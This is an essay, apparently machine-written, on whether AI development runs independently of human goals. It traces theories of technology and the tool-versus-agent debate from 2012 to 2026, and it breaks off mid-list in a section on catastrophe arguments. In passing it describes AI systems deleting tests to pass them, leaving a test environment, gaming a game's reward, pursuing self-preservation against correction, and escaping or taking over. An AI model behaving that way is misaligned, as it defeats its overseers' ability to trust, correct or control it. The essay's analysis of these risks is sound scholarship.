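# Does AI develop independently of human goals, work and wants?

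## What it would mean for AI to develop independently of people

People often speak of artificial intelligence (AI), the family of computer systems that write, translate, recognise faces or drive cars, as something that advances by itself. An everyday example is "AI is coming for your job", which mentions no employer, engineer or investor. This is literally false, since a company has to sell the software and an employer has to decide to replace a clerk with it. But people who say it usually mean that the change will arrive whatever anyone does. The general version of this idea is the independence claim, which is that AI development follows a course that human goals, work and wants do not set. Critics argue that this claim underlies both the warning that AI poses an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) and the opposing reply that AI is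 only a tool.

The habit of talking about technology as an independent force is older than AI. In *Technology as “an all-purpose agent of change”*, Schneider describes students who use the word "technology" to mean a kind of god-like force, and he answers them with a sentence by the historian Leo Marx: "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." Schneider finds the same habit in hopeful and fearful talk about AI. Some people expect data centres to solve the climate crisis that politics did not solve, and others worry about rogue AI and forget the politics of arms races. He objects that such talk makes people give up on governing themselves. He may well be right, but a belief can have bad effects and still be true, so the claim that AI develops independently has to be examined separately.

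### Four claims in one

Somebody who asserts that AI develops independently of people may mean any of four things:

- the work claim: AI development would continue without human work;
- the steering claim: nobody can change its direction or its pace;
- the wants claim: its results do not answer to what people want;
- the system claim: individual AI systems act on aims that nobody gave them.

Any one of these claims can be true while the other three are false. For the work claim, imagine a company with no human workers, whose software designs, trains and tests its own successor. The software still does what its owners set it to do, the owners can redirect it or switch it off, and they sell a product that customers ask for.

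An example of the steering claim would be a market of five firms, each with thousands of engineers improving an assistant that its customers like. A firm that slowed down would lose its customers to the other four, and no authority governs all five, so as things stand nobody can change the pace. Yet people do all the work, the buyers get what they want, and the assistants behave as their makers intend. The political scientist Allan Dafoe bases an account of technological determinism on this kind of competition.

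The claim that AI develops independently of people's wants is harder to isolate, because somebody usually wants the result. Suppose a ministry orders a chatbot to take over its telephone helpline. Officials set the goal and can cancel the project, contractors do the work, and the chatbot runs as planned. The callers wanted a person but get the chatbot anyway. The claim is true of the callers and false of the ministry's finance department, so it has no definite meaning until one specifies whose wants it refers to.

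As for the system claim, suppose an engineer tells an AI system to make a program pass its tests, and the system deletes the tests. Nobody gave it the aim of passing by any means available. But the engineer notices, her colleagues retrain the system, and the next version does what customers asked for.

That last example concerns system autonomy, an individual AI system's ability to act without step-by-step human instruction. The claims about work, steering and wants concern the development path, meaning the sequence of AI systems that come into existence and its direction and pace. A chess program picks every move without help but does not decide what its makers build next. So a report that a system disobeyed its instructions is not, by itself, evidence that AI development is out of control. That conclusion would need a further argument, for instance that disobedient systems have taken over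 the work of building new ones, or that people can no longer correct them.

### Outcomes that nobody chose

Much of what looks like independence comes from people pursuing their own goals, with results that nobody chose. Nobody wants or plans a traffic jam, and no single driver can end it, yet only the drivers' own goals produce it. A jam is a collective-action problem, a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The fact that nobody chose an outcome therefore doesn't show that human goals didn't produce it, or that nobody can change it. A city can reduce jams by charging for the road at rush hour, though that takes somebody with authority over all the drivers.

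Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) retells a real case of this kind from a study by Pertti Pelto. In the 1960s the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland, replaced dogsleds and skis with snowmobiles so that they could do the yearly roundup in a single operation. The winter herding that had kept people and animals close together then lapsed, and tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the mechanised roundups strained pregnant females. Machines and fuel cost cash, many families sold their animals and left herding, and a highly egalitarian society very quickly became unequal.

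The herders chose the snowmobile but not the changes that followed. Winner uses the case to distinguish choices from "adaptive responses" to conditions that a new order has already created. This distinction is a useful correction to the traffic jam example. A family that bought a snowmobile because its neighbours had one was pursuing a human goal, but it had few options left, and saying that "society" chose the outcome would overstate how much choice people had. Winner makes the same point about a badly built supertanker that breaks up and fouls a beach. Decades of human decisions led to the wreck, but most of the people who live with the oil had no part in those decisions.

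### Determinism and "autonomous technology"

Technological determinism is a family of views that combine two separate ideas, that technology develops by its own logic and that it largely determines how society changes. Winner divides the strong form of the second idea into two hypotheses. One is that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition of all its social patterns, and the other is that changes in technology are the most important single source of social change. The best-known statement of this kind is Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill one with the industrial capitalist. The usual objection is that societies also shape their tools, and nobody has found a way to show that technology is the main cause of social change rather than climate, religion, markets or other factors.

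Someone could accept both hypotheses and still think that people decide which machines to build. The independence claim depends on the other idea, that technology develops by its own logic. Winner offers a counterexample. Hero of Alexandria built a primitive steam engine and a cart that ran on wooden rails. If inventions led to their uses by themselves, railways should have followed, but the engine remained a toy and the cart was used only to wheel gods on stage. A determinist can reply that modern societies are different because firms and governments look for inventions and put them to use at once. Winner agrees about the difference, but this reply explains the use of inventions partly by what firms and governments do. The economist Robert Heilbroner, whom Winner quotes, accordingly treated determinism as the problem of one historical period, in which people have set technical change going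 but have only rudimentary means of guiding it.

Winner uses "autonomous technology" as a label for every version of the idea that technology has slipped out of human control. He calls the idea "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, and then asks why so many sober people have had it, among them the physicist Werner Heisenberg and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. His main source is the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who wrote of the "self-augmentation" of technique. Winner reads self-augmentation as the daily work of thousands of scientists and engineers who share certain beliefs, including the belief that if they do not do a thing, somebody else will. He therefore gives no support to the work claim. He does take a version of the steering claim seriously, but his evidence for it is mixed. In 1974 and 1975 molecular biologists called a moratorium on part of their research on DNA,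 the first such moratorium in memory according to Winner, and soon ended it. He reads the episode as a sign of how little anyone can interfere, but it is equally an example of a few people deliberately changing the pace of a field.

Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending, objected to this way of talking. "Men may be captives, but only of other men," he wrote, and he thought the idea of runaway weapons hid the officials who ordered them. Winner grants much of this. He notes that Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, offered unleashed technology as a partial excuse for the regime's crimes, and he rejects that excuse. Winner settles on the term "technological drift" for the way many innovations, each with a narrow purpose, interact with effects nobody foresaw, and the people they harm often organise only afterwards.

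### The bicycle, and what happens later

Social shaping is the view that social choices and interests influence which technologies people build and in what form. The standard example is the bicycle, from Pinch and Bijker's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). They argue that its development from the high-wheeled penny-farthing looks like steady improvement only in hindsight. In the 1880s makers offered a range of designs that people at the time saw as serious rivals. Lawson's Bicyclette had a chain drive to the rear wheel and now looks like the ancestor of the modern bicycle, but it was a commercial failure.

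In their account, the outcome depended on which groups cared about the bicycle and what each counted as a problem. Young men "of means and nerve" rode the high-wheeler for sport. Convention kept women off it but allowed them to ride tricycles. Manufacturers, however, saw women as future customers, and a review of an 1890 exhibition remarked on the number of low-wheeled "safeties" for ladies. Another group, the anti-cyclists, threw stones and pushed sticks into the wheels.

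The air tyre shows the process best. Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration. Sporting riders did not think vibration was a problem, most engineers considered the tyre a monstrosity, and the public laughed at it. Then a racing bicycle with air tyres beat everything on the track. The tyre had not changed, but two of the hostile groups now accepted it as the answer to a different question, how to go as fast as possible. Pinch and Bijker describe the "invention" of the safety bicycle as a process that ran from 1879 to 1898. By the end, everybody took low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres for granted. Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* names women, elderly men and racing cyclists as the crucial groups in their account.

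The tyre also shows a limit of the view. Riders' interest in speed was a social fact, but air-filled tyres were faster on that track for physical reasons that no group could have changed. Pinch and Bijker answer that people had chosen the race as a test, and that speed need not be what matters most in a bicycle. That seems right, though the properties of rubber and air still helped decide who won the contest people had set. In 1993, Winner raised a different objection, that such studies follow the groups with a voice and neglect people who are affected by a technology but never consulted about it. Power also matters among the groups with a voice. The recumbent bicycle, which the rider pedals leaning back, stayed at the margins of cycling after officials barred it from races.

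The historian Thomas Hughes tried to reconcile the two sides by arguing that people's control over a technology changes as it grows. People can direct a young technology fairly freely. Once it becomes a large system, with equipment, organisations and habits built around it, it is hard to redirect and begins to look as the determinists describe. Hughes called this technological momentum. For example, an American city laid out for cars cannot easily return to trams, though nothing forced its planners to design it that way. On this view, the steering claim can be false of a technology in one decade and close to true in a later one. But people can still change a large system if they are willing to accept the expense and disruption.

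### Feenberg's table

Instrumentalism, which most people hold without giving it a name, treats technology as a neutral means whose value depends only on how people use it. *What Is Philosophy of Technology?* (Feenberg, 2003) illustrates it with the American slogan that guns don't kill people, people kill people. The philosopher Feenberg classifies instrumentalism and three rival views by whether they see technology as neutral or as carrying values of its own, and whether they see it as autonomous or under human control.

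| | Technology is autonomous | People control technology |
|---|---|---|
| Technology is neutral | Determinism: technical progress serves basic human needs, and society has to adapt to it | Instrumentalism: technology is a tool for whatever ends people choose |
| Technology carries values | Substantivism: to adopt technology is to adopt a way of life ruled by efficiency and power | Critical theory: designs embody values, and people can choose among designs |

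Feenberg uses "determinism" here only for the optimistic kind. He notes that most substantivists are also determinists, but pessimistic ones. His chief example is Martin Heidegger, who eventually declared that only a god could save us. Feenberg himself belongs in the last box. He argues that guns are not neutral, because a society that arms its citizens differs from one that does not, whatever each gun owner intends. But a legislature can decide which of the two societies to have. Pinch and Bijker fit best in the same box. Hughes does not fit in any one box, because he thinks a technology moves from the right-hand column towards the left as it ages.

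In Feenberg's table, technology is "autonomous" if people take part in every step of its development but are not free to decide what the next step will be. His left-hand column therefore includes the steering claim but not the work claim. By the same test, a traffic jam is autonomous until a city gains the power to charge for its roads, which suggests that the columns describe a society's institutions as much as its machines. Feenberg would probably agree, since he blames our failure to devise institutions for controlling technology and recalls that a century ago people also thought of the economy as a power that no democracy could direct.

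### How people make a language model, and an agent

Most of the current argument about AI concerns language models, systems that engineers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. A training program compares these probabilities with the actual next piece, adjusts the numbers slightly to make that piece more probable, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Companies then usually train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks. They may show it sample answers, give it exercises that a computer can grade, or use human feedback training, which rewards the model for answers that people rate higher.

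An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions. A language model only produces text, so engineers make it an agent by connecting it to software that supplies a goal and a list of allowed actions, such as searching the web or running a program. The model writes out an action, the software performs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next one. The same model can also serve as tool AI, which informs or assists a person but leaves the person to decide and act.

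People choose the texts, exercises, ratings and permissions, but they do not write the rules the trained model uses to reach its answers, and they only partly understand those rules. This is why alignment, getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, is a research problem. It is also why the system claim can be true of a product that people planned and paid for at every stage.

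### Whose goals, whose work, whose wants

The claim that AI develops independently of people is too general to test as a whole, but one can test it on particular cases by asking whose goals set the direction, whose work carried it out, and whose wants the result served. The answers should identify particular people, since "humanity" did not decide to build any given system. One should answer "nobody" only after looking for those people and not finding them.

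The human goals and work behind the snowmobiles are easy to identify. The herders' wish for a quicker roundup and the aims of the firm that sold the machines set the direction. Factory workers built the snowmobiles, and herders drove and maintained them. The result served families who had the cash and skill to keep a machine running, and it ruined others. Wants are more complicated, because along with the snowmobile the Skolts acquired new needs, for washing machines, telephones and chain saws, which a herder of the previous generation would not have listed. Winner calls the general pattern "reverse adaptation" in his book. Mars Hill Audio's introduction to an excerpt from the book explains the term as the adjustment of human ends to match the available technical means. If a technology helps form the wants that it later satisfies, then satisfied users are weak evidence that their wants set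 its course, and one has to ask what they wanted before it arrived.

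## Tool or agent: the dispute from 2012 to 2026

The same calculation can lead to advice or action. A mapping program shows its user a route to the airport, while a self-driving car works out a similar route and drives it. Since 2012 researchers have argued about whether people could limit very powerful AI to giving advice, as tool AI, and who would make that decision. The argument took shape when Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a small research charity that wanted to make future superhuman AI safe. He published the critique, *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), on LessWrong, a discussion site where many of the institute's supporters wrote.

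### Karnofsky and Yudkowsky

In his second objection (which a reader reposted for separate discussion as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*), Karnofsky disputed the institute's assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores several routes on distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

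Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by their instructions. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. An agent then takes that action, while a tool shows a person the action, its likely results, and other actions that scored well. If programmers write the calculation as a separate step, they can follow it with either instruction. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software worked this way or easily could. Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, answered aloud on television but could just as well have listed its candidate answers with their scores. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence in general consists of listing actions and scoring them before doing anything. He concluded that people should expect AGI to be a tool by default, and that a tool would be far safer, because a program with no instruction to bring anything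 about has no reason to trick its user.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, answered a few weeks later in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012). He examined a short program that Karnofsky had sketched in an earlier exchange. It ran through all possible actions, predicted the outcome of each, scored the outcomes by what the user wanted, and reported the action that scored best. Yudkowsky objected that nobody knew how to write four of its parts: the understanding of the user's wishes, the prediction of consequences, a search that avoids checking every possibility, and the explanation at the end. He used Rubik's cube to show how hard the search is. Mathematicians and programmers needed some thirty years to find a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves. A machine that improved on human plans across all fields would have to do original research of that kind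 itself.

Yudkowsky worried most about how an AI would explain its recommendations. If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody may be able to check by reasoning that the protein will fold as promised. Designers would then want to reward plans that people can understand, and for that they need a formula about the user's beliefs, which the machine can satisfy in ways nobody intended. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a LessWrong reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the system answers that death is certain and near, because it predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, which would end the disease at no cost.

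Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were partly addressing different questions. Karnofsky argued that a program that reports is safer than an equally able one that acts. Yudkowsky argued that the reporting program would still be dangerous and that building it would require much the same specialists. Both claims can be true, and Yudkowsky left open whether a tool might be the best design.

They also disagreed about ordinary software. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without anyone's approval, and that trading programs place orders within microseconds. People think of software as something that makes suggestions because they notice only the part they interact with. This is a good reply to Karnofsky's claim that software usually runs as a tool, but it does not refute his claim that it can. A car maker could require drivers to approve every change in the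 fuel mix, but none does because drivers would hate it. The remaining dispute is whether the calculation itself stays harmless as it becomes more powerful, and neither had much evidence on that in 2012.

### Who would choose

Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before rival teams did. He replied that anyone who released an untested agent for that reason would be ignoring ordinary caution out of greed, and would be unlikely to apply the institute's safety theory. He thought the sensible response would be security measures that prevent people from launching such systems. On this view, whether agents are launched depends on developers and on whoever can restrain them.

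Several readers thought that nobody had a choice about whether agents would be built. One commenter on the reposted objection wrote that agents would appear however many safer alternatives existed, because people always build what they know they can build, and compared agents to the atomic bomb. Another replied that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had built a cobalt bomb or a bomb that could crack the planet. The first commenter admitted to overgeneralising and argued instead that a planet-cracking bomb benefits nobody, while AI could bring something "priceless". This argument is better, but it depends on what people want and drops the idea that a technology arrives simply because it is possible.

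In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator gave a more modest account of how tools turn into agents. He writes a script that answers a question, and once it answers reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as he can manage. He made many errors before he learned how to keep such scripts from making a mess, and they still surprise him. He could not imagine wanting one that improved itself. He gives programs more autonomy because he has too much to do, not because he is racing for power, and he hands over only the work he trusts them to do.

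### Bostrom's four types

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expanded the debate's vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014), which sorts advanced systems into four types. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues an open-ended mandate without further instructions. A tool, in Bostrom's sense, is software not designed to pursue goals. The first three differ mainly in how often a person decides what the system does. With an oracle, a person decides on every action, with a genie on every command, and with a sovereign perhaps only once, before switching it on.

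Bostrom did not think the cautious types were safe. The independent writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, lists the problems Bostrom found with oracles. An oracle that aims at correct answers might steer its users towards easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. Even an oracle that works perfectly could give its owner enormous power that the owner might have no right to. Tool mode does not prevent this last danger, because a human is making the harmful decisions.

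Bostrom's doubt about tools concerned the way programmers solve hard problems. They define what counts as a solution and let the computer search for one, rather than writing out each step. A strong enough search can find a plan that fits the definition but that its users would have rejected, such as one that involves seizing more computers. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the AI is often its owner's most capable resource, so the best plan it could recommend may well be to let it do the job. The owner still has to accept that recommendation, but an overworked one might do so gladly.

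### Gwern's two arguments

In a 2016 essay that he has since expanded, Gwern argues that tool AI is unstable even if it is safe, because agents will be better products and better learners than tools.

The economic argument starts from the time a person takes to check a machine's decisions. Suppose the machine takes *m* seconds to make a decision and the person takes *h* seconds to check it. Making the machine *s* times faster cuts the total from *h + m* to *h + m/s*, which can never fall below *h*. If the two times were equal at first, a machine ten times faster leaves the person accounting for ten elevenths of the total, and even an infinitely fast machine only doubles the overall speed. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law. In high-frequency trading, a firm that had a person check each decision would lose to firms that did not.

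The human check can also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players below grandmaster level let the program do most of the play and chose among its suggestions. Gwern says that from about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. He expects the same in other fields, since people who only approve a machine's choices lose the skill to judge them.

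This engineering argument seems right for tasks where speed decides the outcome or where success is clearly defined, as in chess. But people will remove the human check only if buyers value the extra speed or quality more than the check and the law allows them to act on that preference. Gwern openly adds the claim about demand when he writes that autonomous agents "are what we and the free market want". He argues that we want to be at our destination, not to get advice about the route. The "want" in his title is a figure of speech, because the wants belong to passengers, traders and armies. He also concedes that law, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing at once may slow or stop the adoption of agents, although he thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them.

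It also matters who the buyer is. In one of Gwern's examples, YouTube switched from a system that predicted which video a viewer would watch next to one that learned by reinforcement to choose recommendations that earned a reward. The buyer was YouTube, and the example doesn't show whether viewers had asked for the change.

His second argument is that agents will be more intelligent as well as more useful, because acting helps a system learn. He defines actions broadly, to include concentrating on one part of an image, spending longer on a hard question, or asking for a particular training example. In a simple textbook problem, a system given random examples needs on the order of 1/ε of them to get its error rate down to ε, while one given well-chosen examples needs only about log(1/ε). For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is roughly ten examples instead of a thousand. The Go program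 AlphaGo reached professional strength by learning to predict the moves in human games, and became superhuman only after it had played against itself. Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, given enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except give advice.

Most of these actions don't undermine Karnofsky's distinction. A mapping program that chooses which streets to examine first, or which journeys to learn from, still only displays a route. AlphaGo learned by acting, but it could still be used to suggest moves to a human player. The learning argument gives developers a reason to train systems by trial and error, but they can do that without giving the finished system authority over anything. The trivial proof compares how well the two kinds of system perform, not how much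 damage they do when they go wrong.

How a system learned could still affect its safety. If developers train it to achieve outcomes, it may try to achieve them through its advice, which is close to Yudkowsky's worry about the patient. Gwern also notes that GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents convincingly. That weakens Karnofsky's assumption that a system will contain no agent unless somebody writes one in.

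### Drexler's services

The engineer Eric Drexler accepted much of what Gwern had written about speed but denied that it led to general-purpose agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that people should expect "comprehensive AI services", a large and growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, including developing new services. His model case is translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history and chemistry, but its job ends once it has turned one text into another. Some services would be agents, such as the software that drives a car, but they would be stable products that a separate development process had built and tested, and they would not rewrite themselves.

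Drexler therefore asked what a buyer would gain from a single self-improving agent that could do everything. He thought that if services can design spacecraft, prove theorems and build further services, there is surprisingly little practical incentive to create such an agent. He also argued that competition will push people to let machines decide where speed matters, as in missile guidance and financial trading. Strategic decisions are slower, and a system that can make excellent ones can also suggest excellent options. Leaders who choose among those options lose little time and keep their authority. In medical research, he observed, law and professional rules require human oversight, so oversight is part of the task. On this point he has a better case than Gwern, whose examples come mostly from fields where no one is accountable to patients.

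But Drexler grants in his report that a world full of such services would make it easier to build a dangerous agent. He also says that so many people want to realise the dream of AGI that somebody probably will, unless others actively prevent it. This prediction rests on people's ambition, so it holds even if there is no market demand for AGI.

Language models then complicated his picture. He had stressed systems built for particular tasks, but one model can translate, write programs and discuss a diagnosis. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he defended the framework by describing general intelligence as something that flexible systems of services can have collectively. This defence is partly fair, because companies do surround a model with separate components. But it is harder to argue that buyers don't want a single system they can ask to do almost anything.

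### Scientist AI

By the mid-2020s, supporters of tool AI had moved from predicting how AI would develop to campaigning against the direction it was taking. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks, and several colleagues proposed a design called Scientist AI. One part produces theories that could explain the available data, and another answers questions by weighing those theories by their probability. The system's only task is to answer questions, and it reports its uncertainty.

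Bengio and his colleagues want Scientist AI to help scientists and to act as a guardrail on agents that other people build. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm. Suppose it assigns 90 per cent probability to theories on which an action is harmless and 10 per cent to a theory on which the action does harm half the time. The estimated risk is then 5 per cent, and if people have set the limit at 1 per cent, the software blocks the action. A system that reported only its most likely theory would have let it through. Proposing a guardrail means accepting that agents will exist, which is a large concession compared with 2012. Gwern's argument about learning also applies to Scientist AI, because a system that cannot run experiments may learn more slowly than one that can, although it could recommend experiments for people to carry out.

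In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to develop the idea, with donations of about $30 million. Nobody has yet shown that the design can match the abilities of the leading agents. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, instead proposes legislation. He wants governments to cap the computing power used for the largest systems and to impose strict liability on developers who combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, so that tool AI becomes the profitable choice. His proposal resembles Karnofsky's earlier answer about restraining the people who launch agents.

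Others have concluded that restraint will not work. *LLMs as a planning overhang* considers restricting agents while promoting language models as tools, but rejects the idea because machine-learning researchers "love making things" and will build agents anyway. It suggests speeding up research on agents so that they arrive before the planning ability they could draw on grows too large. The start-up Mechanize goes further and calls the choice between tools and agents a false one. But a fondness for making things is itself a human motive, and funders and governments have redirected researchers before.

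### From chatbots to agents

The first widely used language models were tools in roughly Karnofsky's sense. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, wrote text in reply to a question, and the user decided what to do with it. In October 2024 Anthropic offered developers a version of its model Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which filled in forms and placed orders on websites. That year both companies also released agents that write, run and correct computer programs.

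They gave commercial reasons. Anthropic said that a model able to use ordinary software would allow a huge range of applications that earlier assistants could not handle. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and change how much companies produce. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, fierce critics of the laboratories, agree that the motive is commercial. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the laboratories are trying to make AI agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it.

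The same page also claims that engineers could not keep their systems docile even if they wanted to, because training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. As evidence it describes an OpenAI model, o1, that got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The incident suggests that training for results can produce initiative nobody asked for. But OpenAI had trained o1 to solve hard problems and was testing how well it did so. As long as the leading companies are aiming for agents, their products are poor evidence of what would happen if the companies put the same effort into tools.

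Everyone's predictions have had mixed results so far. Karnofsky was right that a very capable general system could come as a tool, and that the two steps are separable, since in 2026 companies still offer the same models both as chatbots and as agents. The readers who told him that tools would not stay tools were also right, and the change took about two years. They were less right about the cause. Executives at a few companies set the goal of building agents, and their engineers did the work. The people who wanted agents included businesses hoping to save labour and programmers, some at the laboratories themselves, who were glad to hand over tedious tasks. Much of the public had not expressed a view, and a clerk whose employer bought an agent may well have wanted the opposite.

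### Clark's "creature"

In his October 2025 speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom (Clark 2025). The child turns on the light and finds clothes on a chair, but when we turn on the light, Clark said, we find "true creatures". He insisted that AI is not a simple and predictable machine, and he accused some people of spending large sums to persuade the public that it is just a tool.

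Karnofsky called a program a tool if it left the action to a person, whereas Clark uses the word for something that its makers understand and control. A chatbot that gives strange advice for reasons its developers cannot explain is a tool in Karnofsky's sense and a creature in Clark's, so they could both be right about it. Clark's best evidence concerns predictability. In 2016 he and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, wrote about a program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game for points. The program learned to score by circling in one spot and hitting the same targets, crashing and catching fire as it went, and it never finished the race. Clark sees the same problem in a language model that is rewarded for seeming helpful. He also reports that Anthropic's newest model more often behaved as though it knew it was an AI, though he says his argument does not depend on whether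 the model is conscious.

None of this makes the development of AI independent of people, although Clark's language sometimes suggests it. He describes AI as "something grown" rather than made, because developers set up the initial conditions and get something more complex than they could have designed. Yet he thinks progress will continue only "as long as we give it the resources it needs". He estimates that the leading laboratories had spent tens of billions of dollars that year on infrastructure for training AI, and would spend hundreds of billions the next. LawZero's $30 million is 0.3 per cent of even $10 billion. Investors and executives decide how to divide that money between agents and tools. Clark ends by asking the public to make demands of companies like his own. He wants people who worry about jobs to force the laboratories to share economic data, and people who worry about misaligned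 systems to force them to publish details about those systems.

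## Whether warnings of catastrophe assume that nobody steers AI

Clark called AI systems creatures but still asked the public to make demands of the companies that build them. Many warnings of catastrophe likewise describe a process that seems to run by itself and appeal to people to stop it. Critics reply that the danger looks so great only because the people who warn of it assume that nobody steers AI. One can test this by listing a warning's premises, deleting those that depend on AI developing independently of people, and seeing what is left.

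The lists below mark only premises about the development path. The system claim is not marked, because a system can act on aims nobody gave it while its makers are still free to change the course of development.

### If anyone builds it

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their thesis, which Lawfare quotes in full, they write that everyone on Earth will die if any group anywhere builds superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people at everything) with anything like today's techniques and understanding of AI.

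The reasoning is older than the book. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the general case that an AI could escape human control, and Yudkowsky and Soares's version takes much the same steps:

1. Developers who use present methods cannot specify exactly what a system will pursue.
2. A system with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running, to gather resources and to stop people from changing its goal.
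3. A superhuman system would win any contest with people who tried to correct it or switch it off.
4. Its plans would leave no room for people, because keeping them alive is unlikely to be the most efficient way to get what it pursues.
5. Therefore, if anyone builds such a system with present methods, everyone will die.
6. Somebody will build one with present methods, because nobody can stop all the developers. **(Steering claim)**
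7. Therefore everyone will die.

Swoboda and colleagues use King Midas to illustrate how hard it is to specify a goal. He wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then he could not eat. The premise about self-preservation is called instrumental convergence, and it rests on the fact that a system cannot achieve its goal, whatever that is, after somebody has switched it off.

The prediction that everyone will die depends on the premise that nobody can stop the developers, but the conditional claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does not. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* misses this difference when it attributes to them the belief that AI research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines. Other accounts keep the condition. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes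 what would happen if companies succeed in their current plans, and AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares may well expect somebody to build superintelligence if governments do nothing. But predicting that nobody will stop the developers is a weaker claim than saying that nobody can. A doctor can predict that a patient will keep smoking without believing that the patient is unable to quit. So even this pessimistic forecast does not strictly require the assumption that nobody steers AI.

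The two authors also ask for action that would be pointless if nobody could change the direction or pace of AI development. Both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. In its statement *The Problem* (2025), MIRI calls for governments to act together to halt or strictly limit the development of superintelligence, and for an "off switch". A reviewer at Astral Codex Ten reports that MIRI thinks the public "might be ready to rise up against AI" if someone puts the case plainly.

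The word "anyone" does make the demand hard to meet. If one company stops and another continues, the danger remains, so an executive who accepts the thesis may decide that her restraint is useless. She may be right about her own company, but that doesn't show that all governments acting together would fail.

Anyone who rejects the conditional warning therefore has to dispute its premises about the system. They could argue, for example, that developers will learn to specify and check an AI's goals before they build superintelligence. Whether developers do so depends partly on how much money and talent they give to the problem, which is again a human decision.

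### Bostrom's completion conjecture

A general theory of technology might restore the deleted premise. The obvious candidate is the technological completion conjecture, which Bostrom stated in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He conjectured that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide.

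The condition rules out the work claim, since the conjecture applies only if people keep doing research. The conjecture does include a limited steering claim, that if physics permits superintelligence and science as a whole continues, somebody will eventually build it, whatever path research takes. Bostrom's condition refers to scientific and technological effort in general, so a ban on AI research alone would not satisfy the exception, and he would have to expect such a ban to fail or lapse eventually.

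But Bostrom's conjecture doesn't specify when technologies will arrive or in what order. It is compatible with a fifty-year halt, and fifty years might be enough time to replace the "present methods" on which Yudkowsky and Soares's warning depends. Bostrom himself recommends influencing the order by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. His conjecture therefore supports the view that superintelligence will eventually arrive, but leaves open whether anyone will build it in the way that Yudkowsky and Soares think would kill everyone.

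The conjecture is also very hard to test because it gives no date. One of Karnofsky's readers pointed out that nobody had built a cobalt bomb, but a believer can always answer that nobody has built one yet. Bostrom granted that the conjecture would be false if people kept doing research but declined forever to develop some important technology, but no observation at any one time could show that they had done so.

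### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Yudkowsky and Soares fear a single superhuman system. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects many AI systems, made by different companies and armies for different purposes, and argues that the wrong ones will spread:

1. AI systems will differ from one another, new ones will resemble earlier ones, and some kinds will spread faster than others.
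2. Where these three conditions hold, the kinds that spread fastest become more common.
3. Competition between companies and between states will decide which kinds spread, and will outweigh the intentions of designers. **(Steering claim)**
4. Selfish systems, meaning those that spread at the expense of others, will outcompete systems that look after people.
5. Therefore the most influential AI systems will be selfish.
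6. Such systems will eventually be more capable than people, who could then lose control of them for good.

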